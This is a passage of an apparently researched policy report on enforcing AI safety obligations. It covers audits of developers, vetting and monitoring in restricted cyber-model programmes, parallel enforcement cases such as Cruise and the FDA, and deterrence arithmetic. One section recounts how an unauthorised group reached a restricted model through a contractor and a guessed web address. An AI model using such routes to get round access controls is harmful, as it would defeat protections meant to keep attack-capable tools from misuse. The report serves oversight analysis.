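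This problem hardly affects an audit of documents, because two auditors checking whether the logs contain 500 questions should get the same count. A regulator could therefore use repeat checks like Gujarat's to confirm whether a developer ran its tests, and leave the harder judgements for later. If it rechecked one finding in five, chosen at random, an auditor that falsified ten findings would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of being caught at least once, compared with 20% for an auditor that falsified one. But there are few large developers, so a regulator could probably afford to recheck every finding about a promised test.

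The Gujarat audits also went to a regulator that could punish the factory. A report under AB 1405 goes to the developer, which could learn that it had skipped 200 questions and keep the report to itself for ten years. An investigator might obtain the report, but only by knowing to ask for it. California's November proposal to give regulators the unredacted findings therefore matters at least as much as its proposal to change who picks the auditor.

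### Should audits be compulsory?

Citizen Portal reports that Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405, telling legislators it was "premature" because auditors lacked objective standards. She said a registry without such standards would produce audits of questionable quality and breed distrust. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, who supported the bill, compared AI audits with the audited financial statements that businesses already rely on.

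Bennett has the stronger argument about tests of models. Accountants have detailed rules for what counts as revenue, but AI evaluators have nothing similar for what counts as a dangerous model. A safety certificate based on weak tests could do harm, particularly if a developer can show it to a court. But an auditor can check whether a developer kept its own written promises without a mature science of evaluation. A compulsory audit limited to that question would be useful now.

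Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. California's duties for large developers start at $500 million in annual revenue, and the $400,000 in credits that METR used would be 0.08% of that. Staff time would add to the cost, and the Hugging Face inquiry covered only one incident, but a developer of that size could pay several times as much without much strain. A start-up might not be able to, so it matters how widely California applies its rules. The governor's office has mentioned baseline standards for all AI developers, while UA.News describes duties for major developers only.

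The risk of leaks is harder to dismiss, because an evaluator with a model's weights, code and training data would attract thieves and probably has weaker security than the developer. SB 813 lets the state consider a cybersecurity lapse when deciding whether to suspend a verifier, but by then the weights may already have been stolen. Developers can reduce the danger by making evaluators work on company premises and computers. However, working among the people they are judging, and depending on them for access, could make evaluators less independent. To counter this, a regulator could rotate the evaluators every year or two and reserve the right to send in a second team without warning. Document audits need less of this protection, because an auditor can count test logs without having a copy of the model.

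## How are users of restricted models and public computing checked?

AI companies and public computing centres usually check who users are before granting access, but they rely heavily on what users say the work is for. Many users are small security firms, university laboratories or individual researchers. The companies and centres keep control of the models and machines, so they can also monitor what users do with them.

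### Who can use a restricted model?

OpenAI's trusted-access programme for cybersecurity, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is open to adults and organisations for defensive work, such as analysing malicious software. Daybreak Red is for advanced security testing, and only organisations can apply.

The tiers matter because the models differ greatly in which requests they complete. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an in-house test made up of requests for advanced attack techniques. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model available only through Red, completed 95.0% of them. The general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, or 2.0% with Blue access. On that test, a dishonest applicant would gain far more from Red than from Blue, which made almost no difference.

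Anthropic began with a much smaller group. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview to 11 named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). It added about 150 more in June, as Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains. Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for Mythos through a programme with three tiers, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

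| Tier | Who can apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations whose staff test security by attacking systems | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems, such as power grids | Up to 25 | None |

In six months, Anthropic went from choosing its partners to accepting applications from individual researchers. Two days is enough time to check a researcher's passport, but probably not to learn much about what they plan to do.

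### Identity is easier to check than purpose

Individuals who apply to Daybreak must show government identification and pass a know-your-customer check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a physical security key, so a thief can't get into their account with a stolen password alone. GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval, and OpenAI accepts requests to the model only from internet addresses on an approved list.

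Anthropic asks Red Team applicants for evidence that it can confirm elsewhere, such as an entry in a public registry. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered as a business for at least a year and employ at least two testers with professional certificates. It must also supply a client reference, or a redacted contract or test report, from the past 12 months. These requirements would stop a criminal from applying through a newly created company, but they would be less effective against a government that already controls a real security firm.

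A user's purpose is much harder to check. A tester hired by a bank and a thief who wants to rob it may ask a model for the same attack code. Anthropic requires in-house testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also requires organisations to attest that they have certain security controls, including background checks on staff for the upper two tiers, but an attestation is still the applicant's own claim. Anthropic reviews Specialized Access applications in depth with the US government, which may know things about an applicant that the company doesn't.

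OpenAI says in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that it does not expect these checks to prevent all misuse.

### What users promise and what suppliers see

Under terms that OpenAI was using in August, an organisation that joins OpenAI's programme guarantees that its application is true and must report any material change. It may give access only to its own staff, for authorised security work, and may not share or sell that access. If it suspects misuse, it must tell OpenAI immediately. It must cover the cost of claims that others bring against OpenAI because of a breach.

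The duty to report changes is meant to address safeguards that lapse after approval, but OpenAI may not learn of a lapse unless the firm reports it or noticeably changes how it uses the model.

Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from Mythos models for 30 days by default so that it can look for misuse, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Software flags suspicious activity, which people then review. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service doesn't yet support human review, so most Bedrock customers can't join the programme.

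Some customers have an exemption that lets them use Mythos without Anthropic keeping their data, so Anthropic has less to examine if a problem is discovered later. Anthropic is preparing a system that would run automated checks on records stored in the customer's own cloud account, which could protect the customer's secrets while still allowing monitoring.

Even after approving a user for Daybreak, OpenAI can block a request that looks too risky or send it to a different model. The programme therefore depends less on having judged the applicant correctly.

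### How unauthorised users got into Mythos

The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a small group got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. The group used a private channel on the chat service Discord and guessed the model's web address. Fortune (2026), relaying a Bloomberg investigation, reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group used leaked information about Anthropic's past practices. Hackers had obtained that information from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

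The group had used the model continuously since its release and still had access when Bloomberg reported on it about two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a contractor's systems and had found no evidence of an effect on its core systems. The wording suggests that Anthropic may have learned of the problem from journalists, although it could have noticed earlier without saying so.

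This group came in through a contractor, so checking the official partners more thoroughly wouldn't have kept it out. Software that looks for cyberattacks might have missed it too, since the group reportedly wasn't carrying out any. Anthropic would have had a better chance of catching it by comparing every account that used Mythos with a list of authorized users.

OpenAI has also relied on outside information to find misuse. It banned accounts it linked to North Korean hackers after a tip from an industry partner, OpenAI (2025) reports. In another case, it connected accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups partly because their users had posted evidence of their work on the messaging service Telegram, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025). OpenAI didn't describe either set as trusted-access accounts, so these cases are weak evidence of how often approved members break the rules.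 But they show that a company that can read its users' prompts may still need outside information to work out who they are.

### Losing access

Software can enforce the simplest conditions. A Daybreak member who switches off the required account security can lose approval. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds the user limit for either of the top two tiers, all its workspaces lose the special access until the organisation is back within the limit.

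Other decisions involve more judgement, and each company makes them under its own contract. OpenAI may suspend or end access at its "sole discretion", without a refund. Anthropic reserves similar discretion to narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. This lets the companies act before they can prove misuse, which makes sense when a delay could help an attacker, but an honest researcher can also lose access because of a mistake.

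OpenAI found a technical problem in its verification process, removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and apologised. The users had to apply again, with no guarantee of approval.

A rejected applicant has few ways to challenge the result. According to a support reply quoted in a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, the process allowed neither retries nor appeals. By November, OpenAI was offering some applicants another attempt, but its support staff still could not overturn a decision or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. Neither company's published programme rules provide for independent review. A customer might be able to sue for breach of contract, but the clauses giving the supplier discretion would make that difficult, and many legal safeguards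 against the state don't apply to a private supplier.

A government can also cut off users who have done nothing wrong. On 12 June the White House directed Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). In response, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, perhaps because it couldn't reliably separate users by nationality. It later restored Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations with the government's approval.

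### Computing time from the British government

The UK's AI Research Resource gives researchers and companies free time on publicly funded supercomputers. The *AI open access call* from UKRI, the UK's public research funder, offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million chip-hours per project on Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol. If each chip performed like an H100 running at 40% of its peak, the largest award would allow about 2 × 10^24 operations. That is 2% of California's threshold and a fifth of the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

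Applicants declare what the project is for, who will use the machine, what it will cost and what subsidies they have received. They must also explain how they will handle ethical questions and responsible research, which is one of the four scoring criteria. Other applicants in the same call score the applications, under rules that prevent reviewers from affecting their own ranking. These reviewers may know the science well, but there is no particular reason to expect them to be good at spotting a dangerous project.

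For awards of up to 10,000 chip-hours, a staff member does what UKRI calls a "light touch review", which includes checking whether anyone has raised concerns about the project's compliance information.

The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* limit users to the project they described. Users may not share accounts or use the machine commercially, and they must give the university information about their work if it asks in order to check compliance. The ban on commercial use could be hard to apply, because UKRI's call also welcomed companies and the early development of AI products.

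Neither these terms nor the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Acceptable Use Policy* requires anyone to test the safety of a model trained on Isambard-AI. Users must obey AI laws and follow government guidance on AI, but a project of this size would probably fall below the thresholds for the strictest duties. A research team could therefore comply with both documents without ever checking whether its model was dangerous.

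After the project, users must make useful results public. UKRI's *Schedule 1*, which sets out grant terms that apply to the machine, refers to Researchfish, a system researchers use to report results such as publications. A list of publications helps a funder judge whether the award was worthwhile, but it wouldn't necessarily reveal that someone had used half the computing time for another purpose.

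The university's own records are better evidence. Each person has a separate user name for each project, so staff can see whose account ran a job and compare the job with the approved plan. They can stop any program if necessary to protect the system or other users. A minor breach may lead only to a report to the project leader or funder, while a more serious one can lead to suspension, termination or a report to the police.

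In April 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked what monitoring or audits would stop users from training models in breach of copyright. The minister's answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), listed investigation, suspension and withdrawal of computing time as possible responses to a suspected breach, but didn't mention routine audits. A host that checks users only when it suspects a breach may miss those who hide their violations carefully.

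UKRI has used a stronger method for technical conditions. Under an earlier scheme, it expected applicants to have used a smaller award to prove that their project was feasible and could run at a larger scale. If they hadn't, it treated the first month as a trial and held back the full award until they proved this. UKRI could do the same for safety, for example by releasing the second half of an award only after the team submitted its test results.

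The United States and the European Union have similar programmes. The US National Science Foundation launched the National AI Research Resource as a pilot in January 2024, and the EU's AI factories offer researchers and companies time on public supercomputers. Both allocate computing time to projects by application, so they could also attach conditions at the start and release the time in stages.

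### Data centres on federal land

The US government briefly planned to attach safety conditions to leases of federal land for AI data centres. Executive Order 14141, which President Biden signed on 14 January 2025, told the defence and energy departments to find sites that companies could lease for large centres. Companies that built there would have had to follow security guidelines, including for protecting model weights, and evaluate the national security implications of the models they developed there. The chip-export rules do not tie a duty to evaluate a model to the place where it was trained.

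President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025 through Executive Order 14318. The new order speeds up permits for large data centres and still makes federal land available to them, but doesn't require developers to evaluate their models. The old order lasted six months, too short to show whether its conditions would have worked. As a landlord, the government could have written inspections into the lease. But it would have struggled to evict a company that had spent billions of dollars on a building, so it would have needed smaller penalties for smaller breaches.

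### Cutting off a user

Anthropic could disable Mythos 5 for all its customers within days of an order from the White House. Nvidia could refuse to sell Megaspeed more chips, but it could not turn off the ones it had already delivered. The supplier of a hosted model can see requests as they arrive, and a computing centre can see which jobs are running, while the seller of a chip may never learn who is using it. A cloud company is somewhere in between, since it has billing records even if it never reads the customer's data.

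This advantage depends on someone noticing the problem in time. If Anthropic deletes a conversation after 30 days and a victim reports an attack on day 40, the best evidence may be gone. Cutting off the user also doesn't take back what the model has already produced. A customer who saved working attack code can still use it after losing access.

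## What happens when the permit comes before the safety work?

In each of the following three examples, companies could operate or sell products while an obligation was still outstanding or in dispute, and public records show how the gap was discovered. Cruise, a self-driving taxi company controlled by General Motors, already had its California permits when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, and it left the dragging out of its first official reports. The AI company xAI ran gas turbines in Memphis for about a year before it had an air-pollution permit. American drug companies can sell some medicines before they finish the trials meant to show that the medicines work. None of these examples involves testing an AI model for dangerous abilities.

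### Cruise's permits and the crash

Cruise needed permission from two California agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licensed its cars to drive without a human driver, and the Public Utilities Commission licensed the company to carry passengers. On 10 August 2023 the commission approved a 24-hour driverless service in San Francisco, despite complaints that the cars held up traffic and emergency crews, according to IoT World Today's *Cruise Self-Driving Taxi Operations Suspended in California*. Within weeks the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet in the city after two incidents, including a collision with a fire engine.

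As a continuing condition of its passenger permit, Cruise had to send the California Public Utilities Commission every report that DMV rules required, including collision reports, according to the commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023). The commission therefore relied on Cruise to describe its own accidents.

On the evening of 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 miles an hour, according to the suspension order from the California DMV (2023). Engineers hired by Cruise to find the cause concluded that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over when it should have made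 an emergency stop.

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise director who had checked the car's data told colleagues that the car had moved forward again and that he believed the woman was underneath. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials later that morning. These details come from a report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, which Cruise filed with the commission (Cruise, 2024).

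### What Cruise told each agency

Cruise spoke to at least seven public bodies on 3 October. Its staff planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging and to let the officials ask questions. They did not describe the dragging aloud, so an official who missed that part of the video would not have known about it.

| Agency | What it received on 3 October | When it received the rest |
|---|---|---|
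| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | The full video, which prompted questions about the dragging | The same day |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency | A briefing in which the dragging did not play, then a copy of the full video, and a written report that left the dragging out | A corrected report on 3 November |
| California DMV | Footage that ended when the car first stopped, according to the DMV | The full video on 13 October |
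| California Public Utilities Commission | A phone call saying that the car stopped immediately on impact | The full video on 19 October |

Cruise disputes part of this account. Its employees said that they had played the full video to the DMV, or tried to, over a poor internet connection, and that the commission had turned down an offer to see it. Quinn Emanuel's forensic review could not establish which video the DMV had seen, but the firm concluded that connection problems probably spoiled three of the day's briefings.

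Cruise left the dragging out of both of its written reports to NHTSA, according to the agency's *Consent Order*, and a bad connection doesn't explain that. NHTSA requires a report within a day of a serious crash and another on the tenth day, and its form calls for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". According to the programmer Luu's detailed notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, a paralegal filed the ten-day report after checking for updates. Nobody had told the paralegal to add the dragging, which had been in the news for five days by then.

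Cruise's leaders were concentrating instead on correcting early news stories, which had blamed the Cruise car for the whole accident without mentioning the driver who caused it. They showed journalists a clip that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman. After they learned about the dragging, they decided not to change their press statement or show journalists the full video.

According to Luu, safety and engineering staff also asked at a leadership meeting on 3 October whether to ground the fleet. The chief executive and chief operating officer said no. Cruise kept its California permits for another three weeks.

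### How the dragging became public

On 5 October, *Forbes* asked Cruise about the dragging. The company declined to comment and stood by its earlier statement. *Forbes* published the story the next day, citing a local politician.

The DMV learned about the second movement from another government agency, which it did not name. The DMV asked Cruise for a more complete video on 10 October and received it on 13 October. The commission had requested video on 5 October in what looked like a routine demand for information, and the DMV told its staff on 11 October that a longer recording existed. Cruise gave the commission that recording on 19 October, the commission's deadline.

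NHTSA received the full video the day after the crash, so the state agencies were asking for a file that federal officials already had. If the agencies had shared a single incident file, the DMV could have compared what it saw at its briefing with NHTSA's copy that afternoon. AI developers will soon have to report incidents to California, New York and the European Commission under different rules, which creates the same opportunity to give each authority a different account.

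### The suspension

On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to offer driverless rides and to test driverless cars. The suspension took effect immediately and had no end date (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). KQED reported that the commission quickly suspended Cruise's permit to carry passengers too.

The DMV gave two reasons for suspending the testing permit. The car's behaviour suggested that Cruise's vehicles might not respond safely when a pedestrian was involved, and Cruise had hindered the department's work by not mentioning the second movement. These reasons don't show whether the DMV would have suspended a company that hid a harmless fault, or one that had the same crash and reported it fully.

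State rules let the DMV suspend Cruise's permit because it saw an unreasonable risk to the public, without first proving a violation in court. Cruise could ask for a hearing within 60 days, but the suspension would stay in force in the meantime. To get the permit back, the company had to show that it had fixed the problems, so delay hurt Cruise more than it hurt the DMV. The DMV suspended the permit 11 days after it got the full video, while the US government blacklisted Megaspeed 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to it.

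On the day of the suspension, Cruise claimed in a statement that it had "proactively shared information" with the three regulators, including the full video. The commission called this misleading because the commission had waited 15 days for a full account. Cruise then stopped all driving nationwide, including with human drivers, and recalled 950 vehicle systems to correct the software. Its chief executive left, and nine others, including senior lawyers and safety leaders, left in December.

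### Did Cruise mean to mislead?

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. In January 2024 it reported that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials.

The firm had not interviewed any of those officials, and both Cruise and General Motors were its clients. Smith (2024) pointed out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about General Motors' own.

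Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a federal crime, giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the agency's investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. Anyone who had read only Quinn Emanuel's conclusion would have been surprised by the admission. The two don't flatly contradict each other, because the firm relied heavily on staff having tried to play the video at briefings, while the charge concerned the written report.

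The investigation was still useful. Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for investigating thoroughly and publishing the results, and much of what outsiders know about that night comes from it. It was stronger on facts, which investigators could check against time-stamped messages, than on what the company's leaders had intended. An AI developer that hires a law firm to review its own incident might get a report with the same strengths and weaknesses.

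The case also led Cruise to review its past crash reports to NHTSA and add necessary details to four others, all involving low-speed crashes without severe injuries. NHTSA does not state how many reports Cruise reviewed, so an error rate can't be calculated. Still, October's reports were not the only incomplete ones, and the other four drew no penalty until a serious crash prompted the review.

### The fines and the cost of losing the permits

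Cruise reached three settlements with public authorities, which General Motors' *Form 10-K* for 2024 sets out:

| Authority | Payment | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | Extra collision reporting |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million | Regular safety reports and meetings for two years, with an optional third |
| US Attorney's Office | $500,000 | Prosecution deferred for three years if Cruise runs a safety compliance programme and reports every year |

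The California Public Utilities Commission fined Cruise $7,500 for each of the 15 days that the company withheld information, which Claims Journal (2024) reports was the maximum the commission could impose. Cruise had first offered $75,000 (California Public Utilities Commission, 2024). *GM's Cruise To Pay Calif. $112K Fine Over Robotaxi Crash* (Chiem, 2024) dates the commission's approval of the final settlement to 20 June 2024, but General Motors dates it to July.

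The commission had earlier cited a law allowing penalties of up to $100,000 per offence, with each day counting as a separate offence, so fifteen days could have brought a penalty of up to $1.5 million. But that law applies only where no other penalty exists, and passenger carriers have their own, much lower limit.

The three fines total $2,112,500. Cruise's expenses in 2023 were about $2.8 billion, or $7.7 million a day, based on figures in General Motors' *Segment Reporting*. At that rate, the company spent as much as all three fines in less than seven hours.

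Losing the permits cost General Motors far more than the fines. It recorded special charges for Cruise of $478 million in 2023, for restructuring, and $1.107 billion in 2024, for restructuring and a change of strategy. The total was nearly $1.6 billion, about 750 times the fines. In December 2024, General Motors announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business.

The suspension did not cause all of this. Cruise lost more than $10 billion between 2016 and its closure while bringing in less than $500 million, KQED reports, and most of that loss came before the crash. When General Motors gave up on robotaxis, it cited growing competition and the time and expense of expanding the business, according to S&P Global. But if the suspension caused even 1% of the special charges, that share would be almost $16 million, more than seven times the fines.

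NHTSA's settlement was more demanding than its fine suggests. Every 90 days, Cruise had to report the benchmarks it used to judge its own safety, including those that would make it reduce operations, and its progress towards them. It also had to report software changes and traffic violations. A regulator could ask an AI developer for similar reports, such as its latest test results and how close each model is to triggering a safeguard. NHTSA had little chance to learn how well Cruise's reporting worked, because General Motors abandoned the robotaxi business less than three months after the agency signed the order.

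### xAI's turbines in Memphis

The dispute over xAI's turbines was about air pollution, not the safety of its models. The company began using gas turbines to power its Memphis data centre in 2024, before the local grid could supply all the electricity it wanted. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and large ones normally need an air permit. In January 2025, xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines.

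The Shelby County Health Department, which issues these permits, considered temporary turbines exempt if they stayed on the site for less than 364 days. xAI also relied on this exemption, which would let it run its turbines for most of a year while officials considered its application. Opponents argued that federal law contained no such exemption for turbines of this size.

In spring 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center, a non-profit legal group, photographed 35 turbines from the air. Memphis's mayor said that only 15 were running, but the group's thermal images showed 33 giving off heat. Heat is good evidence that a turbine is running, though it would reveal little about what a data centre is computing. The images could not measure the turbines' pollution or establish whether the exemption applied.

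In June 2025 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave notice that it intended to sue xAI. On 2 July the county granted a permit for 15 turbines, about a year after xAI had started using turbine power. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency rejected the idea that portable turbines are exempt from permit rules simply because they are temporary. This weakened the county's position, but it was a general rule, not a judgment against xAI.

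xAI had little reason to hurry, because it already had its electricity and a quick decision could only have limited what it was doing. If the county had required a permit before anyone switched on a turbine, xAI would have had to wait for its power, which would have given it a strong reason to file a complete application early.

### Drugs on sale before the final trial

Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had an accelerated approval programme that lets companies sell drugs for serious diseases based on early evidence that they probably work. For example, the FDA may approve a cancer drug because it shrinks tumours, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out. If the drug works, early approval can greatly benefit people who would have died waiting for that trial.

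In September 2022 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, reported that 104 of the 278 accelerated approvals the FDA had granted still had unfinished confirmatory trials. In 35 of those cases, at least one trial had passed its original planned completion date, and one was almost 12 years late. The public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on drugs with overdue trials between 2018 and 2021.

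Those 35 cases are 34% of the approvals with unfinished trials and 13% of all accelerated approvals, but neither figure is the share of companies that miss their deadlines. The 34% makes lateness look more common because it leaves out trials that finished on time. The 13% doesn't count trials that finished late among the late cases, and its total includes recent approvals whose deadlines hadn't arrived. Finding the true share would require counting how many trials missed their original deadline, out of all those whose deadline had passed.

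Some delays have innocent causes. Once a drug is on sale, patients can get it from their doctor, so fewer will join a trial in which they might receive a placebo. But the company also has less to gain from finishing the trial, because success only lets it keep selling the drug, while failure could end those sales.

Withdrawing a drug's approval can take years even after its trial has failed. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. The confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the manufacturer contested the FDA's proposal to withdraw approval, and the drug remained approved until April 2023. A threat to withdraw approval is much weaker when the company can keep selling while it contests the decision. Cruise, by contrast, had to stop its driverless service before any hearing.

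Since December 2022, Congress has let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug early. This moves part of the company's obligation ahead of approval. The company can still sell early, but it has to recruit patients while it needs the FDA's permission. Companies must also report their progress about every six months, and the agency has a faster procedure for withdrawing approval.

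In March 2024 the drug company Regeneron announced that the FDA had declined to approve its lymphoma treatment odronextamab only because enrolment in the confirmatory trials had not progressed far enough. A company that expects such a refusal will start recruiting patients earlier.

Showing that delays have fallen is harder. A drug approved in 2023 with a four-year trial could not miss its deadline before 2027, so a low number of overdue trials among recent approvals would be weak evidence of improvement. FDA cancer specialists reported in 2022 that approvals reached a final answer years sooner when the confirmatory trial was already running at approval. That supports the new rule, but companies that start trials early may also be better organised or more confident in their drugs. A fair test would compare similar drugs approved before and after the law, once their trials' planned completion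 dates have passed.

### Missed deadlines and outside discoveries

In all three cases, the company could keep operating while the work was late or the duty was in dispute. Until the DMV suspended its permits, Cruise could operate without having filed complete crash reports. A drug company could keep selling its drug after missing a deadline, and xAI could run its turbines while its application was pending. Regulators can change this by releasing a benefit in stages, as UKRI has done with computing time.

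The reports that companies had to file were rarely enough to expose a problem. Other officials and a magazine revealed what Cruise had omitted, and a law group used an aircraft to count the turbines. The drug trials are a partial exception, because companies had told the FDA when they planned to finish and official records showed the delays. An inspector general outside the agency still had to add them up. An AI regulator could avoid some of that work by publishing a list of every safety duty with its due date, so anyone could see which were late.

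These cases cannot show how often AI companies neglect their obligations. They are well known because something went wrong, and three such cases could come from 30 permit holders or 3,000. Companies that complied or successfully hid a breach don't appear among them. xAI's case is even harder to count because both the company and the county denied that its temporary turbines needed a permit. Only the drug figures cover a whole programme, but they concern clinical trials that take years, which makes them a poor guide to how often a developer skips safety tests that take a week.

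To reliably estimate how often recipients meet their safety obligations, officials would need a complete list of recipients and a record of what each one had to do and by when. They would also have to check a random sample, including some companies that nobody suspects. The register of large developers that New York is setting up could provide the list.

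## How does enforcement against a developer differ from enforcement against a person?

Once officials know that someone skipped a safety step, they can punish the company or a person, such as the executive who made the decision or the trader who smuggled the chips. A company is easier to find and can pay far more. But it can keep operating while its lawyers contest the case, and punishing it may hurt innocent customers.

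### Three kinds of person

A researcher with access to a restricted model has to meet conditions to keep that access, much as someone on unemployment payments has to attend appointments. An employee or executive holds no permit, but their decisions may determine whether the company meets its permit conditions. A trader who evades the licensing system never accepted any conditions and has no licence to lose.

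| | Person with a conditional benefit | Employee or executive | Trader who evades a licence | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How officials find out | The supplier or benefit office sees the missed step | Messages, minutes and colleagues | Seizures, undercover agents and checks on goods | Filings, audits and insiders |
| Proof of knowledge | Rarely needed | Must concern that person | Attempts at concealment often supply it | Not needed for many civil penalties |
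| Main sanction | Loss of the benefit | Dismissal, a ban or prison | Prison and forfeiture | Fines, extra conditions and lost permits |
| Ability to pay | Low | Moderate, and the employer may pay | Low once the money has gone abroad | High |
| Procedural rights | Often weak | Strong in a criminal case | Strong in a criminal case | Strong, with money to use them |
| Harm to others | Mostly family | Mostly family | Mostly family | Customers, staff and shareholders |

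Officials can often fine a company without proving what anyone knew. A California statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026), imposes a penalty on a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The European Commission can fine a provider that was merely negligent, and BIS can impose civil penalties on an exporter that broke a rule by mistake. For a criminal conviction under US export law, however, prosecutors must prove that the defendant broke the law wilfully.

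Prosecutors can often use a smuggler's own paperwork to prove that he knew the rules. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas trader, had acknowledged in writing that controlled products must stay in the United States unless the government licenses their export, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. He then shipped Nvidia chips to Singapore and on to Hong Kong without a licence.

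Knowledge inside a large company is spread among many employees, as Cruise's incomplete crash reports showed. American federal courts generally treat what employees know and do at work as the company's knowledge and conduct, as long as they acted at least partly for its benefit. Prosecutors can therefore convict a company without showing that its board knew of the wrongdoing, but to convict an executive they have to show what that executive knew and intended.

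In the United States, a person can refuse to give evidence that might incriminate them, but a company can't use that right to withhold its records. Still, a person who receives computing power or another benefit on safety conditions is often in the weakest position, because many suppliers can withdraw access at their own discretion.

### When does it pay to skip a step?

The economist Gary Becker treated crime in a 1968 paper as an ordinary economic choice, in which people weigh what they expect to gain against what they expect to lose. If p is the chance of punishment, F is the penalty and G is the gain from breaking the rule, breaking it doesn't pay when:

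p × F > G

A hypothetical AI developer has an annual turnover of $40 billion and can gain $50 million by skipping a safety test. It takes in $50 million about every 11 hours, so a slightly earlier release might be worth that much. The table compares the largest penalties it could face. The maximum civil penalty under US export law is normally twice the value of the transaction, so that figure is based on the company making its $50 million from unlicensed sales worth $100 million instead.

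| Law | Largest fine | Chance of punishment above which skipping doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, one violation | $1 million | None: even a certain fine leaves a gain of $49 million |
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $1.2 billion | About 4% |
| US export law, civil penalty | $200 million | 25% |

The European figure of 4% refers to the chance of receiving the maximum fine, which is lower than the chance of getting caught. If officials have a 30% chance of noticing the skipped test, a 50% chance of proving it and a 25% chance of then imposing the full fine, the combined chance is 3.75%. Skipping the test is then still slightly profitable, if smaller fines aren't counted. If the developer expects a 10% chance of punishment, the fine has to exceed $500 million, or 1.25% of its turnover, to make skipping the test unprofitable.

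In the formula, doubling the fine deters as much as doubling the chance of punishment, and costs the government much less than hiring inspectors. But Becker recognised that people who like taking risks respond more to the chance of punishment than to its severity. A company might also doubt that officials would impose a billion-dollar fine for one skipped test. In California, raising the chance of punishment can't solve the problem, because a single fine is too small to deter even when it is certain.

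### What the sum leaves out

A developer that skips a test may break the law several times, for example by departing from its framework and then making a misleading statement about the results. At California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation, fines would reach $50 million after 50 violations. If the developer had a one-in-four chance of paying each fine, its expected fines would reach that amount after 200. The penalty section has no rule for counting violations, so if a developer promised 500 test questions and asked 300, a court might find one violation or 200. Fines must also reflect severity, so 200 minor omissions would probably lead to fines of much less than $200 million.

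Bad publicity can harm a company more than a fine. The law firm Steptoe warns in *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* that a developer could also lose its users' goodwill. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server manufacturer Super Micro with smuggling. They hadn't charged the company, but its shares plummeted, Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026) reports.

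Developers can also lose money through suspended permits and lawsuits. Cruise probably lost far more from the suspension of its permits than from its fines. If skipping a test gave the hypothetical developer a 1% chance of owing $10 billion to people its model harmed, its expected liability would be $100 million, twice its gain.

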